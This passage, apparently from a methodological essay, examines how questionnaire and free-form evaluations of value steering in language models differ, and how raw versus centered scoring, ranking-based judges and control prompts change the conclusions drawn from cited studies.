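| Model and language | Strength (α) | Questionnaire: intrinsic / prompted | Free-form: intrinsic / prompted |
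|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 4 | +1.86 / +2.44 | +1.03 / +1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 2 | +1.22 / +1.73 | +0.29 / +0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 4 | +1.54 / +1.02 | +0.63 / +0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese | 2 | +1.20 / +1.36 | +0.34 / +0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese | 4 | −0.29 / −1.71 | +0.35 / +0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Korean | 2 | −1.61 / −1.59 | +0.20 / +0.13 |

Because the scales have different lengths, the gains are given here as percentages of each scale. For Qwen2.5-7B in English, the intrinsic vectors gain 37 percent on the questionnaire and the prompted vectors 49 percent, compared with 10 and 11 percent in free-form answers. The comparison is rough, because a judge may use only part of its scale, but the questionnaire alone would suggest a much larger effect than the free-form answers do. The prompted vectors' gain is also 31 percent larger than the intrinsic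 vectors' on the questionnaire, but only 9 percent larger in free-form answers. This would fit with the shared compliance direction inflating the questionnaire ratings, though the evidence is indirect.

Steering can even raise the score in one format and lower it in the other. This happens in 15 of the 50 pairs of results that Han and colleagues report for the full vectors, which cover three models, five languages and, for two of the models, two strengths. The questionnaire score falls in 14 of the 15. All 15 involve either the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model or Llama at the higher strength. For Llama in English, doubling the strength of the prompted vectors lowered the questionnaire gain from 1.73 to 1.02 but raised the free-form gain from 0.45 to 0.88, so which strength looks better depends on the format.

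A fall of 1.71 points on the questionnaire could mean that the model came to reject the target values, or that all of its ratings dropped, perhaps because strong steering made it worse at using the response options. If all the ratings dropped, the target values could have risen relative to the others even as their raw score fell. The raw target score is consistent with both explanations, but the free-form results make a real rejection of the target values less likely.

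Han and colleagues used two more tests. In one, the model rated 284 prewritten responses to user queries by how similar they were to its own thoughts. The same response biases can affect these ratings as any others. In the other, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the steered or unsteered model's advice on a dilemma expressed the target value more strongly.

The second test doesn't rule out inflation, even though the judge has to choose between two texts, because the judge considers only the target value. If steering made the advice express all ten values more strongly, the steered text would win whichever value was the target. The forced-choice questionnaires discussed earlier don't have this weakness, because the choice is between portraits of two values.

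### Comparing texts and comparing values

The same distinction matters for Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, who replace a judge's ratings with comparisons. For each value, they took 10,000 texts and had language models decide, mostly in pairs, which text expressed the value more strongly. A statistical model then assigns each text an intensity, θ, that best explains the choices. For two texts:

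probability that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

If text A's intensity is 1 higher than text B's, text A should win about 73 percent of their comparisons. Kim and colleagues rescale the intensities to run from −10 to 10. They score a steered model's response by ranking it against texts of known intensity.

Ranking removes much of the inconsistency between judges. When several models rated the same texts directly, they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value in 48 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent with ranking. Agreement with human labels on which of two texts expressed a value more strongly rose from 77.4 to 84.2 percent. The variance between judges also fell from 12.6 to 2.1, though part of that drop may be because the ranking scores are less spread out.

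Ranking removes the effect of the judge's habits in using a scale, but it doesn't center the response's scores. Kim and colleagues estimate the intensities separately for each value, so each score places a response only relative to other texts about that value. A response that scores 5 on both power and benevolence may not give them equal weight. If steering made a response more emphatic about everything, all its intensities would rise, just as raw questionnaire scores would. A researcher interested in priorities could standardize the intensities for each value and then subtract the response's average across values.

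Kim and colleagues have a different goal, which justifies keeping the absolute level. They call a model steerable if the intensity of its response is close to the intensity the user asked for, and centering would remove part of the difference between the two. For example, a response with intensities of 8 on power and 6 on security has the same centered scores as one with 3 and 1, but only the first matches a request for 8 and 6.

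Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, study how to choose the target. Their data set, Re³Culture, covers more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It combines over 1,400 value questionnaires with answers to more than 6,000 questions about specific situations. In these answers, participants say which values should take priority and which response they consider right.

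Like a forced choice, a stated priority shows only how values rank against each other. Yao and colleagues found that questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted the priorities people stated for specific situations, and that these priorities could reverse from one topic to another. A model could therefore match a community's raw or centered questionnaire profile perfectly and still prioritize a different value than the community would in a family dispute.

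The scoring rule also affects steering targets taken from the questionnaire half of such data. If a researcher used raw country averages as targets, the steered model would have to reproduce each country's tendency to agree with survey items as well as its values. Centering the targets would reduce this problem.

### Scoring against a person's priorities

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* uses centered profiles as targets and evaluates the results with relative measures. From the 959 people who completed the questionnaire, the researchers chose 152 whose profiles were as different from each other as possible, eight for each of the 19 values. They then tried to make a model's advice on a dilemma reflect each person's priorities.

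Centering already affects which values the system chooses to steer toward. A classifier rates each value's relevance to the dilemma as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this by the person's score for the value. It then steers toward the two values with the highest products. Suppose tradition is fully relevant (1) and benevolence partly relevant (0.5), and the person scores 3 on tradition and 5 on benevolence, with a mean rating of 3.7. Tradition has the higher product with raw scores (3 versus 2.5), but benevolence has the higher product once the mean is subtracted from each score (0.65 versus −0.7).

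| | Relevance | Raw score × relevance | Centered score × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1 | 3.0 | −0.70 |
| Benevolence | 0.5 | 2.5 | +0.65 |

The system puts benevolence first when it uses centered scores, but raw scores would make it put tradition first, although tradition is one of the person's lower priorities. The scoring rule can thus change the steering itself, before anyone measures the result.

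GPT-4o-mini evaluated the advice by rating from 1 to 6 how strongly each response expressed each of the 19 values. The main measure is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's profile, calculated only over the values relevant to the dilemma. A second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how emphasis is distributed over those values in the response and in the profile. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

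| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B | Rank correlation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | .131 | .176 |
| Prompt with the person's demographics | .133 | .172 |
| Prompt with the full value profile | .292 | .152 |
| Prompt with the selected values | .372 | .141 |
| Selected values plus activation steering | .478 | .133 |
| Selected values plus extra training | .522 | .126 |

If steering made the judge rate every value a point higher, the rank correlation wouldn't change, as long as no rating reached the ceiling. The rise from .131 to .522 is therefore good evidence that the model's expressed priorities moved toward the person's. The correlation doesn't measure how strongly the model expresses those priorities, since a response that barely mentions the relevant values gets the same correlation as a forceful one if both put the values in the same order.

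The divergence may be less robust, depending on how the researchers turn ratings into shares. Suppose a response has ratings of 5, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives shares of 56, 33 and 11 percent. Adding a point to each rating changes the shares to 50, 33 and 17 percent, so the emphasis looks more even although the gaps between the ratings are the same. Converting ratings to shares with exponentials (the "softmax" function) avoids this, because adding the same amount to every rating then leaves the shares unchanged.

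The researchers used a different rule to choose the settings for activation steering. They subtracted the improvement in the opposing values from the improvement in the target values, and also used a score for the quality of the reasoning. This difference also stays the same when all the values rise by the same amount. In the invented example, comparing power with universalism gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for the first attempt and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second. Unlike the centered gain, the difference doesn't depend on how many other values the researcher includes in the average.

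### Do the opposing values really fall?

When steering raises the target value's centered score, at least one other value's score must fall, because the centered changes add up to zero. Schwartz's theory also predicts that values opposite the target will become less important, so it is easy to mistake this arithmetic effect for confirmation of the theory.

Human ratings from the personalization study show how this can happen. Fifty-one people rated how strongly each response expressed six values, three relevant to the dilemma and three irrelevant. The steering prompt named two target values, so presumably two of the six were targets. The table compares responses written with and without the steering prompt. The last column centers the changes by subtracting their average over the six values.

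| | Values per response | Raw change | Centered change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target values | 2 | +0.19 | +0.125 |
| Other relevant value | 1 | +0.01 | −0.055 |
| Irrelevant values | 3 | 0.00 | −0.065 |

Readers' raw ratings rose slightly for the target values and stayed essentially the same for the others. After centering, the other values all appear to fall by about 0.06, even though readers didn't see them weaken. The size of this apparent fall depends on how many values go into the average. If readers had rated all 19 and the other 17 hadn't changed, the fall would have been only 0.02.

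Centered changes can also hide a real fall in a value's score. The next table shows three possible results of steering toward power, whose opposite on the circle is universalism.

| Raw change in power | Raw change in universalism | Raw change in the other eight | Centered: power / universalism / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0 | 0 | +2.7 / −0.3 / −0.3 |
| +2 | −1 | −1 | +2.7 / −0.3 / −0.3 |
| +3 | −1 | 0 | +2.8 / −1.2 / −0.2 |

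The first two rows have identical centered changes, although universalism stayed the same in one and fell by a full point in the other. Only the raw changes distinguish them. In the third row, universalism fell one point further than the other eight values did. This difference is the same in raw and centered scores, so a researcher can use either to test for a specific conflict by comparing the opposing value with values elsewhere on the circle.

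By this test, the curve that Rozen and colleagues found supports Schwartz's theory, because values opposite the anchor scored lower than values a quarter of the way around the circle. Finding out whether the anchor also lowered the opposing values' scores requires the same model's raw scores from before steering.

Publishing the raw and centered changes for every value, along with the unsteered scores, would let readers calculate all the measures discussed here. But even a raw fall may come from role-play instead of the target, so a study also needs a neutral control prompt, which gives the model an identity without naming a value. The effect of the value itself is then:

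effect on each value = score with the value prompt − score with the control prompt

Suppose the control prompt raises all ten values by 0.5. Subtracting this from the changes in the first attempt at the start of this section leaves a rise of 2.5 for power and no change for the other nine values. Those nine therefore rose by 0.5 because of the role-play, and their centered scores fell by 0.25 because of the centering. For steering by activations, the equivalent control could be a random vector of the same length, or the direction that Han and colleagues found in all their prompted vectors.

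The control is necessary even for centered scores, because a prompt can shift some values more than others regardless of which value it names. The averages that Rozen and colleagues published for GPT-4 at temperature zero suggest such a shift. The centered score for hedonism was +0.50 with a title and surname, but averaged −0.31 over all the value anchors. Each value serves as the anchor in turn, so the increases from anchors near hedonism on the value circle and the decreases from anchors opposite it should roughly cancel out, yet the average was 0.81 points lower than with the surname prompt. Being told to emphasise any value at all may make the model play a more serious person, or the surname prompt may have pushed most of the ratings close to the top of the scale. Either way, a researcher who compared the tradition anchor only with the surname prompt could mistake part of this general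 drop for a conflict between tradition and hedonism.
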